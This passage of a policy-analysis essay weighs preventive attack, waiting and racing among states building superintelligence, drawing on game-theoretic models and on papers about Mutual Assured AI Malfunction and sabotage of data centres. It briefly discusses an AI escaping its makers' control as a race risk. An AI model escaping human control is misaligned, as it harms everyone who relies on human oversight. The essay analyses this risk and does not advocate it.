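| 0.7, then 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 6.0 | 7.3 | No |
| 0.7, then 0.3 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 6.4 | No |
| 0.7, then 0 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 3.7 | Yes |
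| 0.4, then 0.05 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 3.0 | 2.35 | Yes |

In the first row, a division that gave D 7 and R 3 would be better for both than war. But R can hand over only 1 of D's 7 today, so it has to promise to give D the rest later. In the next period, keeping that promise would leave R with about 3.3, while it could get 6 by fighting. D can foresee that R would break the promise, so D fights now.

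A state that is already weaker, like Clausewitz's small state, may also fight, as the last row shows. But a follower in AI doesn't have to be militarily weak. China could trail the United States in AI and still be a formidable military opponent, with much to lose if AI later changed the military balance.

High costs prevent war over the large shift in the third row, but in the fourth row D fights despite them because it expects to be helpless after the shift. If war costs each side more than about 4.7, nearly half the value of the whole stake, D will not fight over any shift, even one from certain victory to certain defeat.

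The speed of D's decline matters because R needs time to compensate D. Suppose costs are 1 and D's chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in four equal steps instead of all at once. R could hand over the whole stake for four periods while D was still fairly strong. Peace would be worth slightly more than 6 to D, so D would have no reason to fight even if it foresaw the entire decline.

### What Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts

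The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens every other state, because if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the rest. They therefore expect other states to disable the project before it is finished.

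*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself. The actions the paper describes range from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres, though it considers such strikes probably unnecessary.

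"Superintelligence Strategy" makes a prediction and a recommendation, and a reader can accept either without the other. The prediction is that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default, because AI projects are easier to damage than to protect. Building a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the cost of a project into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it. If a state knows that any frightened rival can stop its project, it has little reason to seek dominance, so a stalemate can develop without a treaty.

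The bargaining model supports part of this. In the version above, D's decline happens whatever R does, but an AI leader can choose whether to build the system that would cause it. In the first row of the table, R gets only 2 if D attacks. If R visibly gave up the chance to grow stronger, D would settle for as little as 6, leaving R with 4. R would prefer that to a war, so a believable threat of attack can prevent the shift without an actual attack.

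However, R would do better still by taking this deal and then growing stronger in secret, which could bring it up to 7.6. The standoff therefore lasts only as long as D can see what R is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this and propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spying alone.

### Whether states should want it

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments deliberately keep this standoff stable, though they don't intend it to be permanent. They compare this approach with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, in which the superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable to each other. They want governments to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, to put large data centres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site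 and report only whether it complied, without revealing the owner's secrets.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a newsletter of the RAND Corporation's initiative on the geopolitics of advanced AI, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience among great powers. It rejects the idea that they should threaten to attack each other to control AI.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy separates the prediction from the recommendation most clearly. He argues that whether to prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how one compares a future that America dominates with one it shares with China. People can reasonably disagree about all three, and their answers lead to opposite advice.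 Someone who prefers the race should secure American AI projects against the most capable foreign spies, while someone who favours MAIM should stop short of that, so that China can see what the projects are doing and disrupt them without using missiles.

A third possibility is to accept the prediction as a warning that racing for dominance is unwise, since it may provoke the attack.

### How likely an attack is

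In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) give the most systematic assessment of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could lead to preventive war. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The newsletter Import AI lists the four variables in their framework, each of which corresponds to an element of the bargaining model.

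**The expected shift in power.** A follower is most likely to attack if its leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, and that the first country's advantage will last. In the model, these beliefs mean a large and sudden fall from *p1* to *p2*. The lasting advantage matters because a follower that expected to recover in a few years would lose less by waiting.

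A state has more reason to attack preventively if it thinks force will prevent its decline. The model assumes that it will, because a war in the model settles everything permanently.

**The costs of those strategies**, which correspond to *cD*, vary a great deal. They may be very low for an attacker whose cyberattack is never traced, while a missile strike could start a major war.

A state's leaders have more reason to fight a rival while they are stronger if they think they will have to fight it anyway. Clausewitz advised the small state to attack only if this condition held.

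Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. The retitled version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both judgements.

The second finding is awkward for the follower's case because it points to the leader as the more likely attacker. A country that already has AGI and expects others to get it is also a declining side. It may be more likely to attack than a follower because it would know what AGI can do, whereas a follower would have to guess. It might also have new weapons that made an attack easier or more reliable.

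People who want governments to take AI seriously try to persuade them that it will be immensely powerful. Import AI concludes from the framework that leaders who believe this are also more likely to consider attacking a rival.

Delaney takes the danger of sabotage more seriously, mainly because of a commitment problem. Before gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the United States could promise not to use it to overthrow the Chinese government. Afterwards, ordinary international pressure would no longer work, so nobody could make the United States keep its promise. China might find a prosperous and friendly America with superintelligence tolerable, but it would have to rely on American goodwill indefinitely. Delaney expects governments to go to extraordinary lengths to avoid putting their sovereignty in a rival's hands.

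Delaney considers one way to make the promise binding. The United States could design its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a system without that restriction. This would address the commitment problem because the restriction would remain after the promise became inconvenient. But the United States might not want to restrict itself, and China would need a way to verify the restriction. He also notes that a decisive advantage wouldn't necessarily make it safe to use force against China. If some Chinese nuclear weapons survived, American cities would still be at risk, so the United States might leave China alone out of self-interest.

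To estimate the chance that MAIM will hold back American development, Delaney multiplies three probabilities:

| Step | Delaney's estimate, if the earlier steps hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | 25% |

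Delaney puts the chance that MAIM works at 25 percent and the chance of serious sabotage at 42 percent. The difference, about 17 percent, is the chance that China sabotages American projects and the United States refuses to back down, which is the case with the greatest danger of a major war. These are one researcher's judgements, and the last two digits of a product of such estimates mean little. They also don't directly contradict the low probability of war in Burdette and Demelash's paper, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, most of which would not amount to war.

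### Can the follower see the shift coming?

In the bargaining model, D knows exactly how far its chance of winning will fall, but a real follower would have to act on a forecast about technology that does not yet exist. Doubt about that forecast can be enough to keep it from acting. In the first row of the table, war today is worth 6 to D. Peace could be worth up to 8.2 if the expected shift never came, but at most 4.6 if it did. D should fight only if it puts the chance of the shift above about 61 percent.

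Delaney thinks China would probably notice in time. He expects it to watch American developers closely and doubts they can keep its spies out. If self-improvement took only days, the follower might find out too late, and if it took many years, the leader might never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney expects it to fall in between, taking months or years, which would leave time to respond.

But spies can more easily report what a rival has built than what it will lead to. Delaney acknowledges this, and notes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. According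 to the same paper, an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were evidently improving themselves very quickly. But the follower might get evidence this strong only when it has little time left to act on it.

A gradual change would also make it hard to decide when to act. The United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war. Delaney calls these salami-slicing tactics. He replies that a threat can deter without a clear red line, because the leader doesn't know how far it can safely go, and that China could begin with minor sabotage to show it was serious. This is a reasonable point about deterrence, but the leader would have to recognize the sabotage as a warning, and covert sabotage can look like an ordinary technical failure.

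Leaders may also expect a shift that isn't coming. Karl Mueller of RAND makes this point in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, arguing that stability depends less on the actual rate of progress towards AGI than on what leaders believe about it. The follower's uncertainty therefore makes a well-founded attack less likely but doesn't rule out one based on a false alarm.

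### Would a strike buy enough time?

A successful attack on an AI project would usually delay it without ending the rivalry, because the leader would keep its researchers and most of its knowledge and could rebuild. In the bargaining model, war settles the rivalry permanently, which exaggerates the benefit of attacking.

If we ignore bargaining and assume that D gets 0.7 of the stake each period before the shift and 0.3 afterwards, an attack that only postpones the shift gains D 0.4 for each period of delay, discounted as before. An attack that costs D 1 is worthwhile only if it delays the shift by at least four periods, because a three-period delay is worth about 0.98 and a four-period delay about 1.24. If the attack costs 3, the delay must last at least 18 periods.

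If each period lasts a year, the cheaper attack would have to set the leader back by about four years. A six-month delay, which Delaney counts as serious sabotage, would be worth less than 0.2 to D. That could justify a cheap covert operation but hardly a missile strike.

A short delay could help the follower much more if it used the time to catch up. If a leader with a six-month lead loses six months, it is no longer ahead, and the shift the follower feared may never come. However, Delaney warns that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while continuing to race. He thinks that if China were worried enough to use sabotage, it would probably also be willing to limit its own development in return for an American slowdown.

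Estimates of how long a delay would last depend on how easily the leader could protect its projects. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that large data centres are hard to hide or bury. Delaney agrees that AI computing is currently concentrated in places that are relatively easy to damage, but says the United States might continue in hardened facilities or spread training across many sites. Either measure would take time and money. Sabotage might also leave the leader's developers unsure whether they could trust their systems with military work. On balance, the attacker has the advantage for now, but a first attack would give the leader a strong reason to prepare for the next one.

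The follower may gain more from using its spies to copy the leader's work than from using them to damage it. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results, and rely on being better at putting the technology to use. In that case, damaging American projects would hurt China's own source of research. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could effectively control AGI built by a private American company. If China can keep copying the leader's systems, its position won't fall very far, so the condition for war isn't met.

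Delaney points out, however, that a country with fewer chips may be unable to compete even if it copies the leader's AI models, since it can run fewer instances of them. The follower's case for force is strongest if copying won't close the gap but sabotage can still delay the leader for years.

### Does nuclear retaliation make it too costly?

The most serious objection to the case for attacking is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Fearon himself makes this objection in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues, thirty years after his article on the causes of war. He argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

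A country with AGI could overcome a well-prepared rival's nuclear deterrent only with a first strike that destroyed essentially all the rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that it could be confident in either. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, and the defender could use decoys to make it harder. Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a preemptive attack.

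Nuclear weapons weaken the follower's case for acting early. A follower that can still destroy the leader's cities after the shift keeps much of its bargaining power, so *p2* falls less. Nuclear weapons also raise the costs of war for both sides. In the example, no shift could justify a war that cost each side more than 4.7, and a nuclear war would surely cost more than that.

Still, nuclear weapons don't deter every kind of attack. Mueller thinks the prospect of American retaliation would do much to discourage a large strike on the country's AI infrastructure, but that some sabotage would be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. An attacker may also believe that nobody could prove it was responsible. Such sabotage carries only a small risk of nuclear war. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for the follower and the sabotage has a 1 percent chance of starting one, the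 risk adds just 1 to the expected loss from acting.

Mueller observes that attacks small enough to conceal may also do less damage. Sabotage that is safe enough to attempt may therefore not delay the leader by the years the follower needs, and a strike large enough to do so could lead to nuclear war. That risk makes covert interference with AI projects much easier to justify on the follower's own terms than a military attack, and much more likely.

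The argument changes if the follower's leaders think that superintelligence would disarm them. They would then expect to lose their bargaining power and their protection, as in the fourth row of the table, where D fights despite high costs. Fearon may be right that this belief would be mistaken, but they would still act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but allows that they might risk nuclear war to prevent a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

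A leader can't easily deter such a follower by threatening to damage its AI projects in return. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might be quite willing to see both sides' projects damaged. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse, and the follower might doubt that the leader would risk a wider war over a limited act of sabotage.

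## The case for waiting, and when it fails

Clausewitz would advise the side whose position is improving to defend and wait, whether it is ahead or behind today. Economists who study how firms decide when to build a factory or start a research project give similar advice. Their reasons for waiting apply regardless of which side is gaining, so the rising side has those reasons to wait in addition to the improvement it expects.

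### What waiting is worth

Waiting to learn more before making an irreversible choice has value, which economists call the *option value of waiting*. The idea is central to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there.

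At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory's expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building it now yields $300. If the firm waits a year, it loses the first widget but can choose to build only if the price has risen. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. An even chance of making $850 in a year is worth $386 today, so the firm gains $86 by waiting, even though building now is profitable. Simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already shown that such gains can be significant.

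Waiting isn't always better. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. And if the firm could always sell the factory for what it paid, it would have no reason to wait.

AI developers can undo some of their choices but not others. A company that publishes a model's trained parameters cannot take them back, and it cannot recover the money it spends on a training run, even if the model performs poorly. But it can use chips bought for one project on another. Option value is therefore a stronger reason to delay a release, or a gamble on an unproven method, than to delay building a data centre.

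In the widget example, the news arrives by itself. With a new technology, somebody may have to try it first, which gives everyone else a reason to wait and watch. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) reviews several models in which other firms learn from the first firm's experience whether the technology is worth having. It also describes a study of 50 markets by Golder and Tellis that, unlike earlier studies, included pioneers that had failed. Almost half the pioneers did not survive, and later entrants were more successful on average. But a study of 112 new industrial products in France found that followers did better the sooner they entered. Firms seem to do better when they let someone else go first but follow soon after.

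Copying is also cheaper than pioneering, because chips and methods improve in the meantime and the imitator may be able to skip experiments that failed for the pioneer.

Waiting protects a party from the first mover's mistakes only if the harm falls on the first mover. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this protection fails in a race to AGI, because a system that escaped control would ruin both sides. That is true of disasters on that scale, but a failed product or a wasted training run mainly hurts the company that paid for it.

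### Waiting until the technology is safer

Waiting also gives researchers time to make a dangerous technology safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states racing to use such a technology first. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period each has the same chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it reaches level 2, use a weaker version it understands better. At level 3 it can use the technology with no risk of disaster. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* is again the level of enmity.

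Suppose both states have reached level 2. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose *e*/2. Suppose also that each use of the weaker version has a 12.5 percent chance of ending the race, including a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Using it once reduces a state's expected loss from rivalry by 0.125 × *e*/2 but adds an expected loss of 0.01 from disaster. These amounts are equal when *e* is 0.16. Both states can wait for the safe version unless enmity is higher than that, which gives each a reason to use the weaker one.

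A state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is poor. But Stafford and colleagues found that if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, it uses the technology it already has. Waiting would let it learn more, but the leader may win first.

Safety research can end the waiting. In one numerical example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version they have if using it carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20 percent, they can both avoid using that version until they reach level 3. Research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would make each use safer but remove the states' reason for holding back.

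When there is more than one equilibrium, these results describe the safest, so real states could do worse. The model also assumes that knowledge grows at the same rate however much a state spends, which makes waiting look more attractive than it would be for a developer whose progress depends on its spending.

### Why two rivals may both hold back

Competition doesn't always destroy the value of waiting, as *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2002) showed. It can do so if the first firm to invest takes everything, because each firm then wants to invest just before the other, and neither can wait much beyond the point where investing breaks even.

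In the model, two identical firms can each pay a fixed cost to start research on the same patent. Once a firm starts, it has a constant chance per year of making the discovery, and the first to make it gets the patent. Until then, the patent's value rises and falls unpredictably. The firm that starts first is the only one doing research for a while, but its rival then has a reason to start sooner, because waiting now risks losing the patent. If the head start is worth little, each firm prefers to wait until the patent is valuable enough for both to start together. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until someone tries to break away near the end.

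Some invented inputs show how much the uncertainty matters. Let research cost 100, let each active firm have a discovery rate of 20 percent a year, and let the interest rate be 4 percent, with no general trend in the patent's value. The formulas in the paper then give these values of the patent at which firms start:

| | Annual volatility of 20 percent | Annual volatility of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
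| A firm with no rival starts | 240 | 591 |
| Two rivals race: the first starts, then the second | 126, then 293 | 167, then 446 |
| Two rivals wait and start together | Not an equilibrium | 1,083 |

When the patent's value is fairly steady, the first firm starts research when the patent is worth 126, barely above the 120 at which a firm working alone would break even. When the value is volatile, racing and waiting are both equilibria, but both firms do better by waiting. If they wait, they start only when the patent is worth nearly twice the value at which a firm with no rival would start.

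In the paper's numerical results, joint waiting becomes more likely when the prize is more uncertain, the discovery is harder to make quickly, or interest rates are higher. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* reaches a related conclusion for firms adding capacity in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for the firms to invest jointly at the date that is best for society.

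Both firms in Weeds's model have the same prospects, so neither is the rising side. Their waiting shows that having a rival is not enough to justify moving early. But each firm waits because the other would see it start and respond. An AI developer that could start a large project in secret might get a head start without setting off a race.

### When the improvement depends on investing now

Expecting a better position can still justify moving early if the improvement depends on investing now, or if the rival might take the prize first or act to prevent the improvement.

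A company that expects to be stronger in two years is usually assuming it will keep investing. If it stops, it may not get stronger. Strictly speaking, such a company is not yet the rising side, because its position would not improve if nobody acted.

A developer that would improve anyway may do better by waiting to invest. Suppose it has a fixed sum to spend on a new AI system. Spending it this year yields 100 units of research progress, while spending it next year, when chips and methods are better, yields 150. Its staff will produce another 200 units next year in either case, so waiting gives a total of 350 units, against 300 for investing now.

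Now suppose that a system built this year also raises the staff's output next year by a proportion *g*. A system built next year comes too late to do this. Investing now gives 100 + 200(1 + *g*), while waiting still gives 350. Investing now is therefore better if 200*g* is more than 50, or *g* is more than 25 percent.

The threshold depends on how quickly costs are falling. If they fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, waiting a year would yield four times as much progress, and the speed-up would have to exceed 150 percent. The threshold also depends on how much the rival can copy. If a rival of the same size copied half the speed-up, the developer's gain over that rival would be only 100*g*, and the threshold would rise from 25 to 50 percent.

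The case for investing early is much stronger when a speed-up compounds. If better tools lead to more research, and more research leads to still better tools, a year's delay can lose more than a year's worth of extra output. Weeds notes that if research becomes more productive with experience, the first firm's advantage is permanent instead of temporary, so the incentive to go first is stronger. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show that even a tiny head start can keep rivals out if they can't leapfrog the leader. A developer whose rivals can leapfrog it has less reason to invest in a small lead.

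### When the rival would get there first

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied what happens when two firms could both gain by waiting but each fears that the other will move first. In the following invented example, the payoff from moving first depends on the date:

| Date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from moving first | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

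Coming second always pays 3. If both firms move on the same date, neither gets the advantage of being first, and each gets 3.

A firm with no rival waits until date 3 and gets 6, but a firm with a rival can't count on that. If neither has moved by date 3, both will move then, because moving first pays 6 and coming second pays only 3. Since they move together, they get 3 each. A firm that foresees this does better by moving alone at date 2, which pays 4. Its rival reasons in the same way, so both move at date 2 and get 3 each. Neither moves at date 1, because moving first then pays only 2.

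Both firms therefore move early even though they know the prize would be larger later, and each gets half of what a lone firm would. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the threat of preemption leaves two competing firms equally well off. As Hoppe explains, if firms can move at any moment, each tries to move slightly before the other, until they reach the moment when leading is no better than following. In the example, if the payoff rises steadily between dates 1 and 2, that moment is halfway between them.

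The outcome depends heavily on what second place is worth:

| Payoff from coming second, or from moving together | Date of the first move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 3 |

Tan assumes that second place in the race to AGI is worth close to nothing because the winner would dominate the loser militarily and economically, so both developers move at date 1. If the second developer can copy the system cheaply and still sell it, second place might be worth 4.5. Then neither gains by moving at date 2, so both can wait for date 3. If second place were worth more than 6, each would want the other to go first.

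In Hoppe's model, the value of moving second depends on how likely the technology is to succeed. Firms rush to adopt a technology that will probably work, but if it will probably fail, each prefers to let the other try it first. A small fall in the odds of success can therefore lead firms to wait instead of rushing, which leaves both better off.

The two firms could also avoid moving early if they could rely on a coin toss to decide who goes first at date 3. Each would then expect 4.5 from waiting, but only 4 from moving at date 2. Fudenberg and Tirole similarly found that in their model, both firms can wait until the late date that is best for them jointly if the gain from preempting is small enough.

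The firms in this example are identical, but a rising side has to make the same comparison. Its better future position doesn't help if a rival can take the prize before then. Even so, it should move early only if moving at the last date before the rival does is worth more than coming second. Suppose the rival is in decline and will move at date 2 whatever happens. To get in first, the rising side would have to move at date 1, which is worth 2. Coming second is worth 3, so it should let the rival go first.

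### When the rival would act to prevent it

A declining rival may try to obstruct the rising side because it expects that side's position to improve. If the rising side hurries to get through this dangerous period, it can make the danger worse, because a sudden shift in power is harder to settle peacefully than a gradual one.

Suppose a developer needs three years to reach a position where its rival can no longer stop it, and the rival has a 10 percent chance each year of attacking successfully. The developer's chance of getting there is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. It could get there in two years by hurrying. But if the faster pace alarms the rival and doubles the risk of a successful attack to 20 percent a year, the developer's chance of getting there falls to 64 percent. Hurrying helps only if the risk stays below about 15 percent a year.

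If the developer could hide its progress and cut the danger to 5 percent a year, it would have an 86 percent chance of reaching the better position without hurrying. As the earlier example showed, a declining side has less reason to fight if it doubts the shift is coming. But a large AI project is hard to hide, and a rival that discovers the concealment will have little reason to believe the developer afterwards. A rival that can't see what is happening may also assume the worst.

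Reassurance avoids that problem, but the rising side has to give something up. In the example, an agreement that removed all of the danger would be worth having even if the developer had to give up as much as 27 percent of what it hoped to gain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses one such bargain, in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Each side keeps the bargain out of self-interest. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

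Hurrying makes more sense when the rival won't react to it, perhaps because the rival has already decided to attack as soon as it can. If the danger in the example stays at 10 percent a year whatever the developer does, finishing in two years instead of three raises the developer's chance of success from 73 to 81 percent. The developer should still compare this with spending the same money on protecting its project, which could reduce the danger without alarming the rival as much.

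### What a developer would need to know

A developer can test whether its improvement depends on investing now by estimating where it would stand in a year if it froze its spending and its rivals did not. It also needs to measure how much its newest systems speed up its own research, then subtract whatever rivals would soon copy. Expecting AI to accelerate AI research in general isn't enough, because every developer might get the same speedup.

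The danger of obstruction is harder to judge because it depends on what the rival believes and can do. The developer knows its own plans, but the rival will respond to how those plans look from outside. To justify hurrying for this reason, the developer would need evidence that the rival could stop it later, that moving faster would not greatly increase the danger, and that neither secrecy nor an agreement would work better.

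To judge whether a rival would get there first, the developer needs to know how soon it would notice the rival's move. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why this matters for two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did. Both stop by a definite point if each can see at once that the other has stopped, but if news travels too slowly, both may continue indefinitely, because if one stopped, the other might not respond in time. Similarly, a developer that would learn of a rival's project early enough to respond can wait longer before committing.

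A developer also needs to estimate how likely the rival is to move first. Uncertainty about this favours waiting more than people in a race might expect. In the game above, a developer at date 2 can take 4 now, or wait for 6 and risk getting only 3. It should move now only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the rival will take first place while it waits. If second place is worth nothing, the threshold falls to one third. Two developers who both put the chance at 50 percent could therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagree about how well a latecomer would do.

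## The case that racing provokes the attack it fears

A rising side that hurries can alarm its rival into attacking. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state racing to build superintelligence should expect this, because the beliefs that make racing look sensible also give its rival a reason to attack. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire AGI.

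### What a racer has to believe

Katzke and Futerman think the case for racing needs two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. This would require a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it became decisive. The second is that states act rationally to protect their survival and understand how superintelligence would affect it.

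Katzke and Futerman argue that a racer who accepts both assumptions should expect its rival to accept them too, though they defend neither themselves. If American leaders think a Chinese superintelligence would leave America at China's mercy, Chinese leaders have the same reason to fear an American one, and might strike data centres and chip factories before the Americans finished building it. Katzke and Futerman call such a strike preemptive, but it would be preventive by Gray's definitions.

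On this argument, a racer could avoid provoking an attack in three ways, but each has a problem. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the racer would have nobody to beat. The racer might hide its project, but the energy use, construction and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rival might think its chance of winning was good enough that it didn't need to attack. That requires a close race, in which the leader would not have the long lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work.

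Espionage creates a similar problem. A rival that can steal the racer's work keeps pace with little effort, but one that can't falls behind and has more reason to attack. Strict security against theft would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy.

The objection to the first way out is less convincing than the others, because a rival that isn't racing today may start later, and a racer may want military superiority for its own sake. Katzke and Futerman exclude the second motive by assuming that states mainly seek security.

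### Which dangers depend on the rival

Katzke and Futerman warn that, besides leading to war, a race could end with the winner losing control of its AI, or with a few people in the winning country gaining control over everyone else. Unlike war, these two dangers don't depend on the rival deciding to attack.

Two objections to racing would hold even if China would never attack. The first is that an AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a sudden jump in capability would leave them little time to develop safeguards. A competitor close behind adds pressure to cut corners, but the danger exists without one. The second objection, concentration of power, depends even less on a rival. Whichever company, official or agency controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup easier.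 Racing makes this worse because it encourages secrecy and leaves no time for public debate.

### Whether the prize is as large as racers think

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that an AI system's dominance may depend on how far its capabilities exceed a rival's. A state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Racers tend to imagine instead that there is a level at which a system dominates everything below it.

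They give several reasons why a leader may struggle to get that far ahead. Followers can train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the models outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies in 2025 at level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only the top level would keep out the best-resourced states. A leader also has to turn better AI into large numbers of drones and other weapons, and slow progress in robotics could delay this. Rapid self-improvement might still open up a large gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, and with them its advantage.

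Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say these doubts should lower the value of racing only modestly. They summarize their argument by adjusting the payoffs in a simple game between two states:

| Payoff to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As racers see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Also doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
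| Also counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes the game a *prisoner's dilemma*. The last row is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other will.

Doubting the prize isn't enough to produce this result. In the third row, racing and holding back have the same payoff if the rival holds back, and racing has the higher payoff if it doesn't, so a state with any doubt about its rival should race. The last row includes the benefits of cooperation, and there a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman also describe a trust dilemma, but their payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 0 for holding back alone and 1 for a race, so the threshold is only one in nine. Both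 sets of payoffs are illustrative, so neither threshold is an estimate of how much trust the United States and China would need.

The two papers' arguments are also in tension. If superintelligence conferred only a modest advantage, the leader would have less reason to race, but the rival would also have less reason to attack. Racing might then be wasteful but unlikely to cause a war. War is a danger if both governments believe the advantage would be decisive, whether or not they are right.

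### When a rival would not attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best models. An American race might therefore not provoke China for now, though a large enough American effort could change Chinese views.

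Mazarr also doubts that a rival could tell when to attack. Katzke and Futerman are right that a huge project would be hard to hide, but that visibility would also help states check that neither was breaking an agreement. If developers learned to train such systems with far fewer chips, or across many scattered sites, both attacks and inspections would become harder.

Finally, the rival may be unable to stop the project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists this among its reasons to doubt that states would resort to preventive war. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman reply, in effect, that an attacker would only need to remove the leader's advantage, not destroy everything, and might hope to keep the war limited. They cite a war game in which states that fell behind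 regularly resorted to direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about how real governments would act, because its players didn't risk the destruction of their own cities.

### If restraint hands the advantage to someone else

A racer can accept that racing is dangerous and still argue that holding back is worse. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. By this reasoning, if the United States considers all these outcomes equally bad, it should build.

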